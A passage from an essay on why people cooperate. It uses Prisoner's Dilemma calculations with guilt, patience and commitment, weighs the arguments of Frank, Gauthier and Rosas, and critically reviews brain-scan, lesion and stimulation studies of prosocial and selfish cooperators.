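Suppose Ana feels guilty whenever she exploits someone who has cooperated with her, and minds the guilt as much as losing *g* points. If the stranger cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − *g* by defecting. Cooperating is therefore her best reply to a cooperator when *g* is at least *T* − *R*, which is 2. This is true whether or not they will meet again or anyone is watching. Volkov gives an everyday example. He would save money by eating at a café he had never visited and running off without paying, but he doesn't.

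Guilt of this kind doesn't make Ana cooperate with everyone. If the stranger defects, she doesn't exploit him by defecting too, so she compares 0 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defects. When both players move at once, she has to guess what he will do. Let *q* be the probability that he cooperates. She can expect 3*q* from cooperating and *q*(5 − *g*) + (1 − *q*) from defecting, so she cooperates when *q* is at least 1/(*g* − 1). If *g* is 2, she has to be certain that he will cooperate. If *g* is 3, a probability of 1/2 is enough, and if *g* is 5, 1/4 is enough.

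When both players feel this much guilt, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each wants to cooperate if the other will. The players can still end up defecting, but only because they don't trust each other.

### Calculation in a repeated game

Ben feels no guilt, so his *g* is zero. He is playing repeatedly against a stranger who cooperates until Ben defects and then never forgives him. Let *d* be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. By defecting Ben gains *T* − *R* = 2 points at once. From then on both players defect, so in each further round he gets 1 point where he would have had 3, a loss of *R* − *P* = 2. The number of further rounds he can expect is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation pays when the gain is no bigger than the expected loss:

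*T* − *R* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*R* − *P*)

Equivalently, *d* must be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), or 0.5, the same threshold as before. At that threshold, Ben faces one more round on average, in which he would lose the 2 points he had gained.

If *d* is 0.5 or more, Ben and Ana behave the same way towards this stranger. If it is lower, Ben defects in the first round, while Ana cooperates as long as she trusts the stranger to do the same.

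### Impatience

Ben has so far treated a point in a later round as worth the same as a point now, provided the later round takes place. Many people are less patient than that. Let *b* be a factor that multiplies the value of everything after the present round, so that a player with a *b* of 0.5 counts future points at half their value. With guilt included as well, a player cooperates when

*T* − *R* − *g* ≤ *b* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*R* − *P*)

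Suppose *d* is 0.6. A player can then expect 1.5 further rounds, so defecting loses him 3 future points. If he is perfectly patient (*b* = 1) and feels no guilt, he compares a gain of 2 with a loss of 3 and cooperates. If his *b* is 0.5, the loss counts for only 1.5 and he defects. If guilt then takes 0.5 off the gain, the gain is also 1.5, which is just enough to make him cooperate again. In a single round, guilt would have to take off 2, four times as much, for him to cooperate.

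| Probability of another round | Guilt a patient player needs (*b* = 1) | Guilt an impatient player needs (*b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Guilt and foresight can therefore substitute for each other in some situations. Someone with a weak conscience who understands consequences well may cooperate as reliably as someone with a strong conscience who never thinks ahead, provided they expect to meet their partners again. With a partner they won't see again, the first person has less reason to cooperate, while the second would still feel guilty about cheating.

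The impatient player without guilt also fails to keep to his own plan. The evening before the game, all the rounds are still in the future, so he halves both the gain from defecting and the loss, and he plans to cooperate. When the first round comes, the gain is immediate and he halves only the loss, so he defects. By his own calculation the night before, this is a mistake, because he can expect 7.5 points in total from steady cooperation and 6.5 from defecting.

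### Conscience as self-control

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Robert Frank argues that moral emotions serve as self-control. People feel guilt at the moment of temptation, so impatience doesn't lead them to discount it. With a guilt penalty of 0.5, the impatient player keeps to the plan he made the night before and ends up with more points.

Frank's theory explains what guilt is for, which some other explanations of morality leave out. Game theorists have tried to explain fairness by showing that people who learn from their payoffs often end up sharing equally. Volkov reports the philosopher Justin D'Arms's objection that nobody in such a model needs to feel guilty about taking more than half, because noticing the lost income should be enough to deter them. It would deter a patient player, but an impatient one can notice the loss and still take more than half.

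Guilt is a roundabout remedy for impatience, since evolution might have just made people more patient. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that Frank attributes this to path dependence, because evolution modifies what already exists and doesn't find the perfect solution. Collins suggests that impatience may have served people well before they had many chances to trade with the same partners, and that it may still be useful in some situations. A feeling that counteracted impatience only when someone was tempted to cheat would then have been more useful than patience about everything. Collins admits that this history may not be true.

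A machine's designers may be able to avoid the problem, because they can choose how much weight the machine gives to later rounds. If they set *b* to 1, it needs no guilt to carry out its own long-term plans. But it would still be in Ben's position when there was no later round.

### Conscience as a way to make promises credible

Frank also claims that emotions let people make promises that others can believe. Suppose the stranger moves first and Ana sees his move before making hers. If she had no conscience, she would answer cooperation with defection. The stranger would foresee this and defect, and they would get 1 point each. If he knows that guilt would take at least 2 points from her for defecting, he can safely cooperate, and they get 3 points each. Ana ends up 2 points better off because her conscience removes an option she would otherwise have used.

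Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells a story from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper would like to let his victim go but is afraid that she will turn him in. She promises not to, but he can't believe her, because she would lose nothing by breaking her word once she was free. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could inform on the other. Few victims have anything bad enough to confess. But if breaking a promise would torment her, and the kidnapper can tell that it would, he has reason to believe her and let her go.

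The theory depends on that proviso, because a hidden conscience would restrain Ana without winning her anyone's trust. Frank (1987) gives the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage when other people are deciding whether to trust you.

People without a conscience could fake having one. If the stranger thinks there is a probability *m* that Ana has a conscience, he expects 3*m* points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so he will trust her when *m* is above 1/3. In a town where half the people have consciences, he could reasonably trust everyone, and cheats would earn 5 points from dealing with him while honest people earned 3. Frank replies that emotions are hard to fake, and that people wouldn't have come to rely on them as signals otherwise.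 He also expects honest people and cheats to coexist, because people stop checking when nearly everyone is honest, which lets cheats do well, and the few honest people seek one another out when nearly everyone cheats.

Collins doubts that faking is so difficult, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that if cheats fail mainly because people find them out afterwards, reputation matters more than blushing. This seems right for people who deal with each other often. In a town where everyone hears about everyone else, Ben has a selfish reason to behave well and doesn't need a conscience to be trusted. Frank's theory is most useful for encounters like the kidnapping, where there is no reputation to consult and the parties won't deal with each other again.

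*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) corrects Frank's game theory by arguing that emotions can work as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas, because their function is to help people settle which game they are playing. The sums above are consistent with this, since two players with enough guilt are in an assurance game. Frank could accept the new description and keep most of his theory. But even two people with strong consciences may both defect if they can't recognise each other.

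### Gauthier's rational commitment

David Gauthier, whose ideas Danielson turned into programs, tried to show that reason alone could provide the same commitment. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared straightforward maximisers, who always do what will earn them most given what the others are doing, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. Danielson's conditional cooperator was a simple version of a constrained maximiser. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person who could choose between the two would become a constrained maximiser.

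Katharine Browne defends Gauthier in a chapter of Musschenga and van Harskamp's *What Makes Us Moral* (2013). She explains that his argument depends on how well people can read each other. If character were completely visible, constrained maximisers would cooperate among themselves and exclude everyone else. If it were completely hidden, straightforward maximisers would exploit them. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that we can judge whether someone is disposed to cooperate better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

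Recognising other people's dispositions better than chance may not be enough for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward maximisers. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 80% of the time and defect against each other otherwise, and straightforward maximisers fool them 30% of the time. In single rounds with random partners, a constrained maximiser averages 1.65 points and a straightforward maximiser 1.6. If the straightforward maximisers fool them 40% of the time instead, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8. With these payoffs and this mix of people, constrained maximisers have to recognise each other more than two and a half times as often as they are fooled to come out ahead.

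So constrained maximisation is rational only in some populations. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009) also presents Gauthier's conclusion as conditional. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that the conditions are narrower still, and that the reasoning may work only for one person joining a population of people who follow simple rules and don't choose rationally. The calculation above assumes that half the population are constrained maximisers, which nobody can assume if everyone is still deciding whether to be one.

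The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit raised a different objection, that it could be rational to become the sort of person who keeps agreements without being rational to keep a particular one when the time comes. In an example Gauthier borrowed from Hume, two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, and the neighbour helps first. Once the first farmer's crop is in, she has everything she wanted from the agreement, and she would only lose a day's work by helping him in return.

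Gauthier replied that she couldn't have got the help if she reasoned like that. To assure her neighbour sincerely, she had to intend to help him, and she couldn't intend to if she believed that helping would be irrational when the day came. A person who judges every act separately by what it will bring her will therefore harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that we should judge dispositions by how well they serve us, and count an act as rational if it comes from a disposition it is rational to have.

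Browne accepts this, but I find the objection stronger than the reply. Gauthier shows that the farmer would be better off if she were going to keep her word, but not what will make her keep it once doing so does her no good. If she would feel guilty enough about breaking it, she prefers to help, and we can explain her choice without revising the theory of rationality. A purely calculating farmer needs something else to hold her to her earlier decision. In a machine, that could be a program that prevents it from reconsidering.

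Gauthier's farmer also falls between Ben and the promise-keeper. She adopts her rule out of self-interest, as Ben might, but follows it even when breaking it would benefit her. In the last round against a partner she trusts, she cooperates and Ben doesn't. Kant would still say that her honesty has no moral worth if profit was her only reason for becoming honest.

### Rosas on deceit

Constrained maximisers do well only while cheats seldom fool them, and selfish people have good reason to become better cheats. In another chapter of Musschenga and van Harskamp's collection, Alejandro Rosas argues that deceit threatens cooperation more than selfishness does. He supports this by imagining three populations.

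Everyone in the first population is selfish and can read everyone else's intentions perfectly. If someone plans to defect, his partner sees this and defects too, so each person does better by forming an intention to cooperate and carrying it out. They behave just like moral people, although none of them cares about the others. Danielson's programs were in much the same position because they could check one another's principles.

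The second population is also selfish, but its members can read one another only imperfectly. They learn to fake signs of good intentions. Eventually their partners do worse than they would by guessing, and cooperating with people who look cooperative becomes a mistake. Cooperation dies out, and deceit then brings no benefit either.

In the third population, many people want to treat others fairly for its own sake. They don't try to deceive anyone, so at least some signs of good character are genuine, and people who pay attention can tell real fairness from imitation more often than not. Cooperation survives alongside cheating. Rosas concludes that human cooperation needs a motive for fairness that doesn't serve some further purpose.

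Rosas therefore disagrees with Frank, who holds that a perfectly patient egoist would cooperate without emotional help. Rosas thinks patience would only make the egoist a more careful cheat. Suppose the unforgiving stranger notices a defection with probability *c*. This multiplies Ben's expected loss by *c*, so *c* has the same effect in the inequality as *b*. With *d* at 0.6, a perfectly patient player without guilt cooperates only if the chance of being caught is at least two in three. Guilt helps with both impatience and the chance of going unnoticed, because Ana knows what she has done even if the stranger doesn't.

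Hume described such a person as a "sensible knave", who keeps the general rule of honesty and takes advantage of all the exceptions. The political theorist Edward McClennen, as Browne quotes him, thinks people can usually judge strangers' trustworthiness from their record and from what friends and family say. This works against careless cheats, but the knave would have an excellent record.

Rosas also responds to the biologist Richard Alexander, who thought that people who aren't close relatives cooperate out of disguised selfishness. According to Alexander, we praise fairness and believe in our own good nature because people who deceive themselves are better at deceiving others. Rosas argues that this is circular. Self-deception could be useful only if people already preferred fair partners, so it can't also explain why they value fairness. The criticism is sound but limited, because Alexander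 could reply that an egoist has a selfish reason to prefer fair partners.

Rosas's populations are thought experiments, and he didn't simulate them. In the second he assumes that deception improves faster than detection, and in the third that detection keeps up. Different assumptions could give different results. His argument is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get reliable cooperation from self-interest alone.

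Rosas includes motives and desires as well as emotions among the states that could make someone fair, so this is not an argument that cooperation needs emotion. It requires only that the person wants others to do well for their own sake. A man who forces himself to treat people fairly because he thinks they matter as much as he does would qualify. Railton's proposed machine, which gives other people's goals weight of their own, would also qualify if a weight in a program can count as a motive. Ben doesn't qualify, because looking further ahead doesn't make him want others to do well for their own sake.

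### Conditions that separate the three

The next table shows what to expect from each kind of cooperator under pressure. It assumes that Ana's guilt is strong enough to make her cooperate in a single round, that Ben is patient, and that the promise-keeper normally has enough self-control to follow his rule.

| Condition | Emotional route (Ana) | Calculated cooperation (Ben) | Principled control (the promise-keeper) |
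|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| No observers | Holds, unless the feeling is fear of blame | Fails | Holds |
| Weak victim, who can't retaliate | Usually holds | Fails | Holds if the rule protects the weak |
| Distant victim | Likely to weaken | Fails if the victim can't retaliate | Holds if the rule covers strangers |
| Provocation | Likely to fail | Holds while forgiving pays | Holds while self-control lasts |
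| Mental load | Holds | May fail | Likely to fail |

Ben fails in each of the first four conditions because he loses nothing later by cheating now. With a weak partner he may not even need to hide it. Rosas notes that repeated play supports cooperation only between players of roughly equal power, since a dominant player can impose unfair terms that the other has to accept. Gauthier's constrained maximisers do no better here, because they have no reason to make agreements with those who can't contribute anything, such as infants and animals. Browne suggests widening the idea of self-interest to include the concern for others that evolution has given us. That would cover infants and animals, but only by adding the kind of motive Gauthier was trying to do without.

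A distant victim is a problem for Ana because she may not feel much about someone she never sees. Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* describes some indirect evidence for this, from experiments in which Greene scanned people's brains while they judged ways of causing a death. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge, than when it was "impersonal", such as throwing a switch. These cases differ in how directly the person causes the harm, and distance is only part of that. The participants were also judging other people's conduct, not resisting temptation. Still, a person whose honesty depends on feeling might find it easier to cheat an insurance company's customers than someone sitting across the table.

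Provocation is the one condition in which Ben may do best. Suppose the stranger usually plays tit for tat but has just defected by mistake. Ana's guilt no longer holds her back, because he hasn't cooperated, and she may also be angry. If she retaliates and the stranger copies her, they can keep punishing each other in turn, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Ben works out that he will earn more by letting the mistake pass if the probability of another round is above 2/3. The promise-keeper will let it pass if his promise was unconditional and he can control his temper.

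Frank thinks anger can be useful as well as harmful. People are less likely to cheat someone who will retaliate even when doing so harms her, so a reputation for anger protects her, just as a reputation for guilt makes others trust her. But anger that reliably deters cheats will also make her retaliate when deterrence has failed and revenge can only do harm. She may also retaliate before finding out whether the other person made a mistake.

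Mental load, such as having to remember a long number while playing, should affect Ana least, because her urge to cooperate doesn't depend on calculation. If Rilling and colleagues are right that people like her need effort to defect, load might even make her cooperate more. The promise-keeper needs effort to cooperate, so load should make him cheat more often. Ben is harder to predict. Load may make him forget to think about later rounds, but if he has played many long games, cooperating with a familiar partner may have become an effortless habit.

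## Evidence that people cooperate through different mechanisms

Ana, Ben and the promise-keeper are invented, and we can't tell from people's moves in a long game whether real people differ in the same ways. Psychologists have looked for such differences by scanning people's brains while they play, testing patients with brain damage, and using magnetic pulses or weak electric currents to change how one part of the brain works.

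### Psychopathic traits and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Rilling and colleagues scanned 30 people from Emory University, half of them women, while each played two Prisoner's Dilemmas of 20 rounds. The players had met their two partners and believed they were playing with them, but a computer program chose the partners' moves. It used a forgiving form of tit for tat, which answered defection with defection only 67% of the time. A bogus personality test had put each player in a "red" or a "black" group, and one partner wore a wristband in the player's group colour.

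Afterwards, the players filled in two questionnaires about psychopathic traits, such as shallow emotions, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt. None of the players had a diagnosis of psychopathy. A "high scorer" was someone who had more of these traits than the other players.

The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. Rilling and colleagues compared each player's brain activity when choosing to cooperate with their activity when choosing to defect. On average, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when players defected, but this difference was smaller in high scorers. The orbitofrontal cortex responded more to cooperating than to defecting only in low scorers. Players whose orbitofrontal cortex was more active during cooperation tended to have a dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that was more active during defection, with a correlation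 of −0.58 between the two areas' responses to cooperating versus defecting.

Based on these results, Rilling and colleagues think that low and high scorers have opposite emotional biases, though the bias is weak in high scorers, and that each group needs cognitive control to override its own. If they are right, Ana would have to make an effort to cheat, while a high scorer would have to make an effort not to.

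The scans don't show why a high scorer would make that effort. Rilling and colleagues allow for both principled control and calculated cooperation, but one finding they cite fits calculation well. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues found that people who turned down an immediate reward for a larger one later showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex relative to emotional areas. High scorers showed a similar balance when they cooperated, and cooperating also means giving up money now for more later. But the promise-keeper gives up the same money, so his brain might show the same balance. His behaviour in the last round would distinguish him from Ben. The players knew there would be 20 rounds, but Rilling and colleagues analysed their choices over the whole game.

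High-scoring men were not very good at calculated cooperation. They were more likely than other men to defect straight after a round of mutual cooperation, and the program often retaliated. High scorers also showed less activity in the right amygdala when a partner exploited them, which may mean that exploitation bothered them too little for them to learn to avoid it. Rilling and colleagues take this as a sign that people need social emotions as well as calculation to decide well. Whether that follows depends on how much the players lost by defecting, and defectors lose little against a forgiving partner. The players earned dollars, but with the points from Ana and Ben's game, someone who defected once and then went back to cooperating would gain 2 points and lose about 2 in the next round.

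The evidence from behaviour is fairly weak. Rilling and colleagues report 108 correlations between questionnaire scores and what happened in the games. Thirteen were statistically significant, and about five would be expected by chance. All 13 involved the same questionnaire. Eleven were found when the 15 men were analysed separately, and none was found in the women. The measures also overlap (a player who cooperates less will also experience less mutual cooperation), so chance results would tend to cluster.

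The brain results also have problems. The link between psychopathic traits and the orbitofrontal cortex appeared only with partners who wore the player's colour. When the researchers measured the amygdala by its anatomical outline, its link with psychopathic traits appeared only with partners who wore the other colour. They identified the dorsolateral area with a fixed-effects analysis. This method can pick out a region that is strongly active in only some participants, and it is poorly suited to drawing conclusions about people outside the sample. They then used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction.

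High scorers also reported much the same feelings as everyone else. The players rated their guilt, anger, happiness and other emotions after each kind of outcome, and the only significant difference was that high-scoring women reported less trust after mutual cooperation. Rilling and colleagues suggest that high scorers gave the answers they thought were expected of them. If they are right, the evidence for an emotional difference comes almost entirely from which parts of the brain were active.

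### People who prefer equal shares

Other researchers have compared people by their social value orientation, which is how they prefer to divide resources between themselves and someone else. In a typical question, people choose between 500 points each, 600 for themselves and 200 for the other person, or 500 for themselves and nothing for the other person. Those who consistently choose the equal split are called "prosocials", and those who consistently choose the 600 points are called "proselfs". Social value orientation is closer to the difference between Ana and Ben than a psychopathy score is, because it measures how much someone cares about the other player's winnings.

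Emonds and colleagues compared prosocials and proselfs in a Prisoner's Dilemma in 2011. *Neuronal correlates of social decision making are influenced by social value orientation* (Kuss, Falk and colleagues, 2015) reports that prosocials showed more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and proselfs showed more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Emonds and colleagues interpreted the prosocials' activity as intuitive moral concern and the proselfs' as control or deliberate strategy. A working paper on the same comparison, *Comparing the neural basis of mixed-motive versus coordination games* (2008), reports that proselfs switch from competing to cooperating when the payoffs change so that cooperating also serves each player's own interest, while prosocials cooperate at a high rate in both games. This difference in behaviour is good evidence for two kinds of cooperator, and it doesn't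 depend on interpreting a scan.

Fermin, Sakagami and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of economic preferences in the structure and function of the amygdala*, scanned 15 prosocials and 18 proselfs and measured the size of brain areas as well as their activity. The left amygdala was larger in prosocials and in people who cooperated more. The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was larger in proselfs, and the left one was larger in people who cooperated less.

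In one study's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the participant moved first and the partner saw the move before replying. In prosocials, the amygdala became active early in the seconds before the choice. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex became active later, and only when they were about to defect. In proselfs, the dorsolateral area was active throughout, whether they went on to cooperate or defect.

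This fits Ben better than it fits Rilling and colleagues' account of high scorers. If proselfs used control only to hold back an urge to defect, the dorsolateral area should have been more active when they cooperated. Fermin and colleagues think instead that proselfs are always calculating what will benefit them. They had reason to calculate in this game, because a partner who saw them cooperate might cooperate in return. The prosocials' activity before defecting is harder to interpret. They may have been calculating a selfish gain for once, or struggling with a choice they thought was wrong.

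In some of the trials run by Kuss and colleagues, participants received the same payoff whatever they chose, and decided only whether someone else got more or less. Selfish participants chose the generous option 92% of the time, about as often as prosocial ones. However, they took longer over these choices than over any others, and they showed more activity than prosocial participants in two areas near the middle of the prefrontal cortex. Kuss and colleagues conclude that selfish people have to think harder to be generous. But the extra thinking can't have been an effort to resist greed, since participants gained nothing by choosing the less generous option. Perhaps people who seldom consider another person's payoff are slower to do so.

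### Fairness with and without the threat of punishment

Speer and Boksem (2020), in *Decoding fairness motivations from multivariate brain activity patterns*, tried to distinguish people who share because they care about others from people who share because it benefits them. They gave 31 participants €20 at a time to divide with a partner. In the ultimatum game, the partner could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the dictator game, the partner had to accept it. Someone like Ben should be generous only in the ultimatum game, while Ana and the promise-keeper should share in both.

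The participants included both kinds of people. On average, they offered €8.65 more when the partner could reject the offer, but some offered almost the same in both games. Every participant's ultimatum offers averaged at least €8.50, so those who made similar offers in both games were generous in both. Comparing the two games gives much clearer evidence about motive than the scans of repeated games do.

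Speer and Boksem then trained a computer program to tell from brain activity which of the two games a person was playing. When the program used areas associated with cognitive control, it was more accurate for people whose offers differed more between the games (a correlation of 0.48). The relationship was similar for areas associated with thinking about other people's minds. According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2020), where both researchers worked, this suggests that selfish people consider their partner's reaction and control their greed only when they face a penalty, whereas prosocial people share intuitively and need no control.

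The conclusion about selfish people is plausible, although their brain activity might have differed just because they were choosing different sums. The conclusion about prosocial people doesn't follow. If the promise-keeper had promised to share equally, he would have to hold back his greed in both games, and his brain activity would be similar in both because he was making the same effort. The study can therefore distinguish Ben from the other two, but not Ana from the promise-keeper.

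### Honest people and cheats

Psychologists who study honesty have had a similar debate. The "Will" hypothesis holds that people are tempted to cheat and need cognitive control to be honest. The "Grace" hypothesis holds that honesty comes naturally and people need control to cheat. In 2020 Speer, Smidts and Boksem published evidence that each hypothesis is true of some people. Abe (2020) describes their experiment in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*.

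Participants looked at pairs of pictures and earned money each time they said they had found three differences. They believed that every pair had three, but half had only one or two, so the experimenters knew that any claim to have found three in those pairs was false. Most earlier tasks, such as asking people to report whether they had correctly guessed a coin toss, could show that someone was probably cheating overall but not which reports were lies.

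Some participants hardly ever cheated and others cheated constantly. The inferior frontal gyrus, an area on the side of the frontal lobe, helps people hold back a response. When it was more active during a trial, frequent cheats were more likely to be honest on that trial, while people who were usually honest were more likely to cheat. Speer and his co-authors concluded that cognitive control helps people act against their habit, whether the habit is good or bad.

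This matches what Rilling and colleagues thought they had found, but it comes from a different task with a better record of what each person did. Abe points out that the results don't show whether overriding a good habit is the same process as overriding a bad one. In a later paper, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, Speer and colleagues argue that the mechanisms differ. If so, cognitive control may be more than one mechanism.

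The team also tested the idea by putting people under acute stress (*The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*). Stress considerably increased cheating among people who already cheated, and slightly reduced it among honest people. We would expect this if stress weakens control and leaves people to follow their habits. But the main analysis left out the most extreme 10% of participants, because someone who always cheats can't cheat more. When everyone was included, stress mainly affected the cheaters.

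The evidence is mixed. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, paid people to judge which side of a square contained more red dots. When it was unclear whether the honest answer and the profitable one conflicted, honest people took longer than dishonest people and gave fewer self-interested answers. They seem to have needed more control to be honest. Whether people lean towards honesty may also depend on the situation. Abe cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people lean towards dishonesty when the lie harms nobody in particular, but not when it has an identifiable victim. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, published in January 2026, still describes the evidence on whether honesty is intuitive as conflicting.

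### What an active brain area can show

Most of these studies use activity in a brain area as evidence of a particular mental process. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and Russell Poldrack explained in 2006 why it is risky. Experiments usually establish the opposite connection, that a process such as self-control activates a certain area. The inference is reliable only if other processes seldom activate the same area.

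Suppose a brain area becomes active in 80% of tasks that need self-control and in 40% of tasks that don't. Before seeing a scan, we think a player is as likely to be using self-control as not. If the area is active, the probability that the player is using self-control rises from 50% to 67%, which is weak evidence. If the area became active in only 10% of tasks that don't need self-control, the probability would rise to 89%.

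Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is weak evidence of cognitive control because the area is active during so many tasks. These include abstract reasoning and, as Kuss and colleagues note, holding things in memory. Speer and Boksem tried to reduce the problem by choosing areas that were consistently active across 598 earlier articles on cognitive control. This strengthens the evidence that control activates those areas, but to infer control from their activity, we also need to know how often they are active without it.

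Researchers have also interpreted activity in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex differently. Rilling and colleagues treat activity in the orbitofrontal cortex as a sign of emotion, while Kuss and colleagues treat activity in the overlapping ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a sign of deliberation. If the same sort of activity can support either conclusion, scans alone can't show whether someone is cooperating through emotion or cognitive control.

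The studies of habits are also hard to interpret because brains often respond more strongly to unusual actions, whether or not the person had to overcome any resistance. Lying is unusual for an honest person, as answering honestly is for a habitual cheat. To find out whether a brain area contributes to cooperation, researchers have to see what happens when it is damaged or when they interfere with it.

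### Brain damage

In *Dissociable contributions of the prefrontal cortex in group-based cooperation* (2018), Julian Wills and colleagues tested patients with brain damage using a public goods game, in which contributions benefit everyone in the group but each player gains by contributing nothing. The study included 33 patients and 26 healthy volunteers, according to Quartz's *A psychology experiment unexpectedly discovered a man who can't cooperate*. In each of 20 rounds, participants received $8 and either kept it or shared it with a group of four.

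Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex cooperated less, and those with more extensive damage cooperated least. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex cooperated more, and damage to the amygdala made no clear difference. This suggests that people need cognitive control to cooperate and can do so without relying much on the areas that researchers associate with emotion. However, only eight of the patients had frontal damage. Quartz emphasises one who had lost most of the dorsolateral area and never cooperated, but in a later experiment with a similar game, seven of 42 healthy students never cooperated either.

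The lesion results seem to contradict those of Fermin and colleagues. They found that people with a larger dorsolateral prefrontal cortex cooperated less, so we might expect people who had lost part of it to cooperate more. *The Social Neuroscience of Cooperation* (Wills, Hackel and colleagues, 2019) cites the volume study in support of the view that deliberation makes people selfish, and the lesion study in support of the view that people need restraint to cooperate.

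The contradiction may be only apparent, because the size of a brain area can be a result of how someone lives as well as a cause. Fermin and colleagues mention an experiment in which monkeys developed more grey matter in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala after being moved to larger social groups. A person who spends years working out which choices benefit them might develop a larger dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in the same way. If an accident then destroyed that area, they could lose the ability to see that cooperating is in their interest. In that case, Ben would have a larger dorsolateral area than Ana and would also be more likely to stop cooperating if it were damaged.

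The patients' dispositions before their injuries also matter. If Rilling and colleagues are right, damage to the dorsolateral area should make people like Ben and the promise-keeper cooperate less, but Ana should cooperate as much as before or more. The patients and volunteers in the lesion study together cooperated only 38.5% of the time, so most of them may have leaned towards keeping the money. In such a group, the damage would reduce average cooperation even if it had no effect on the few people like Ana.

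Newer lesion studies conflict with the finding about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), 25 patients with damage there chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or for another person. They made less effort for the other person than healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere did. Patients with damage near the midline of the region behaved more antisocially, while those with damage further to the side were more prosocial than patients with other injuries. A study that treats the whole region as one area could therefore find either more cooperation or less, depending on where its patients' damage is. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) found that damage to this region also made people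 worse at learning which choices would benefit someone else.

### Changing the brain or the mood

Researchers can randomly assign healthy people to receive brain stimulation, so, unlike in studies of brain injury, they don't need to know what participants were like beforehand. In 2006 Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex while people responded to offers in the ultimatum game. The participants accepted more of the low offers, even though they still judged these offers unfair. They seem to have kept their sense of fairness but become less able to give up money to act on it.

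This experiment shows why reverse inference needs checking. Disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex led Knoch's participants to reject fewer unfair offers, but they should have rejected more if the area suppressed an angry urge to reject the money. Suppression had been the natural interpretation of an earlier scanning study, which Rilling and colleagues cite. In that study, people who accepted unfair offers showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, relative to an area that responds to unpleasant things.

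In a 2013 study, Christian Ruff and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the right lateral prefrontal cortex of people who were deciding how much money to share with a partner. When they made the area more excitable, participants shared more if the partner could punish them, but less if the partner couldn't. When they made it less excitable, both effects reversed. The participants' opinions about what was fair didn't change.

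This is the best causal evidence here for calculated cooperation. The same stimulation made people share more when they could be punished and less when they couldn't, as if it had made everyone slightly more like Ben. This also counts against the idea that people usually share voluntarily through principled control. If participants had been making themselves share to follow a rule, strengthening control should have made them share more even when nobody could punish them. But a few promise-keepers in the group wouldn't have shown up in the average. A stronger test would measure people's social value orientation first, then check whether stimulation changes sharing in opposite directions for prosocials and proselfs.

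In *Left Amygdala and Putamen Activation Modulate Emotion Driven Decisions*, Eimontaite, Schindler and colleagues (2019) got 20 people to feel sympathy or anger towards a partner before a Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants cooperated most after sympathy and least after anger. After sympathy they were quicker to cooperate than to defect, while after anger, or with no particular emotion, they were quicker to defect. This supports the claim that emotion can lead people to cooperate. It also suggests that the same person can cooperate through emotion in one game and not in another, so Ana and Ben may differ partly because of how they feel about this particular stranger.

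### One process that weighs the options

On a value-based account, everyone uses a single valuation system, and cooperating is easy for people who value it highly and hard for people who don't. Hackel, Wills and Van Bavel (2020) tested this idea in *Shifting prosocial intuitions*.

Researchers analysed scans of 42 students who each played 100 rounds of a public goods game with strangers. In every round a student had $8 to keep or give. The experimenters doubled each gift and split it among four players, so giving cost the giver $4 and brought the other three $4 each. Because the students never met the same person twice, a selfish player had no reason to give. On average the students gave in 34% of rounds.

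Activity in the ventromedial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex depended on whether a choice matched the person's usual preference. Neither area was consistently more active for giving or for keeping. The ventromedial area was more active when generous students gave and when selfish students kept their money. The right dorsolateral area was more active when either group did the opposite. The two areas also became more closely coordinated when people acted against their preference, though that relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.23).

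The pattern for generous people agrees with earlier studies, but the pattern for selfish people doesn't.

| Study | Dorsolateral activity in people who lean towards cooperating | Dorsolateral activity in people who lean towards self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Rilling and colleagues | Higher when they defect | Difference smaller, perhaps reversed |
| Fermin and colleagues | Higher when they defect | High whatever they choose |
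| Hackel and colleagues | Higher when they keep the money | Higher when they give |

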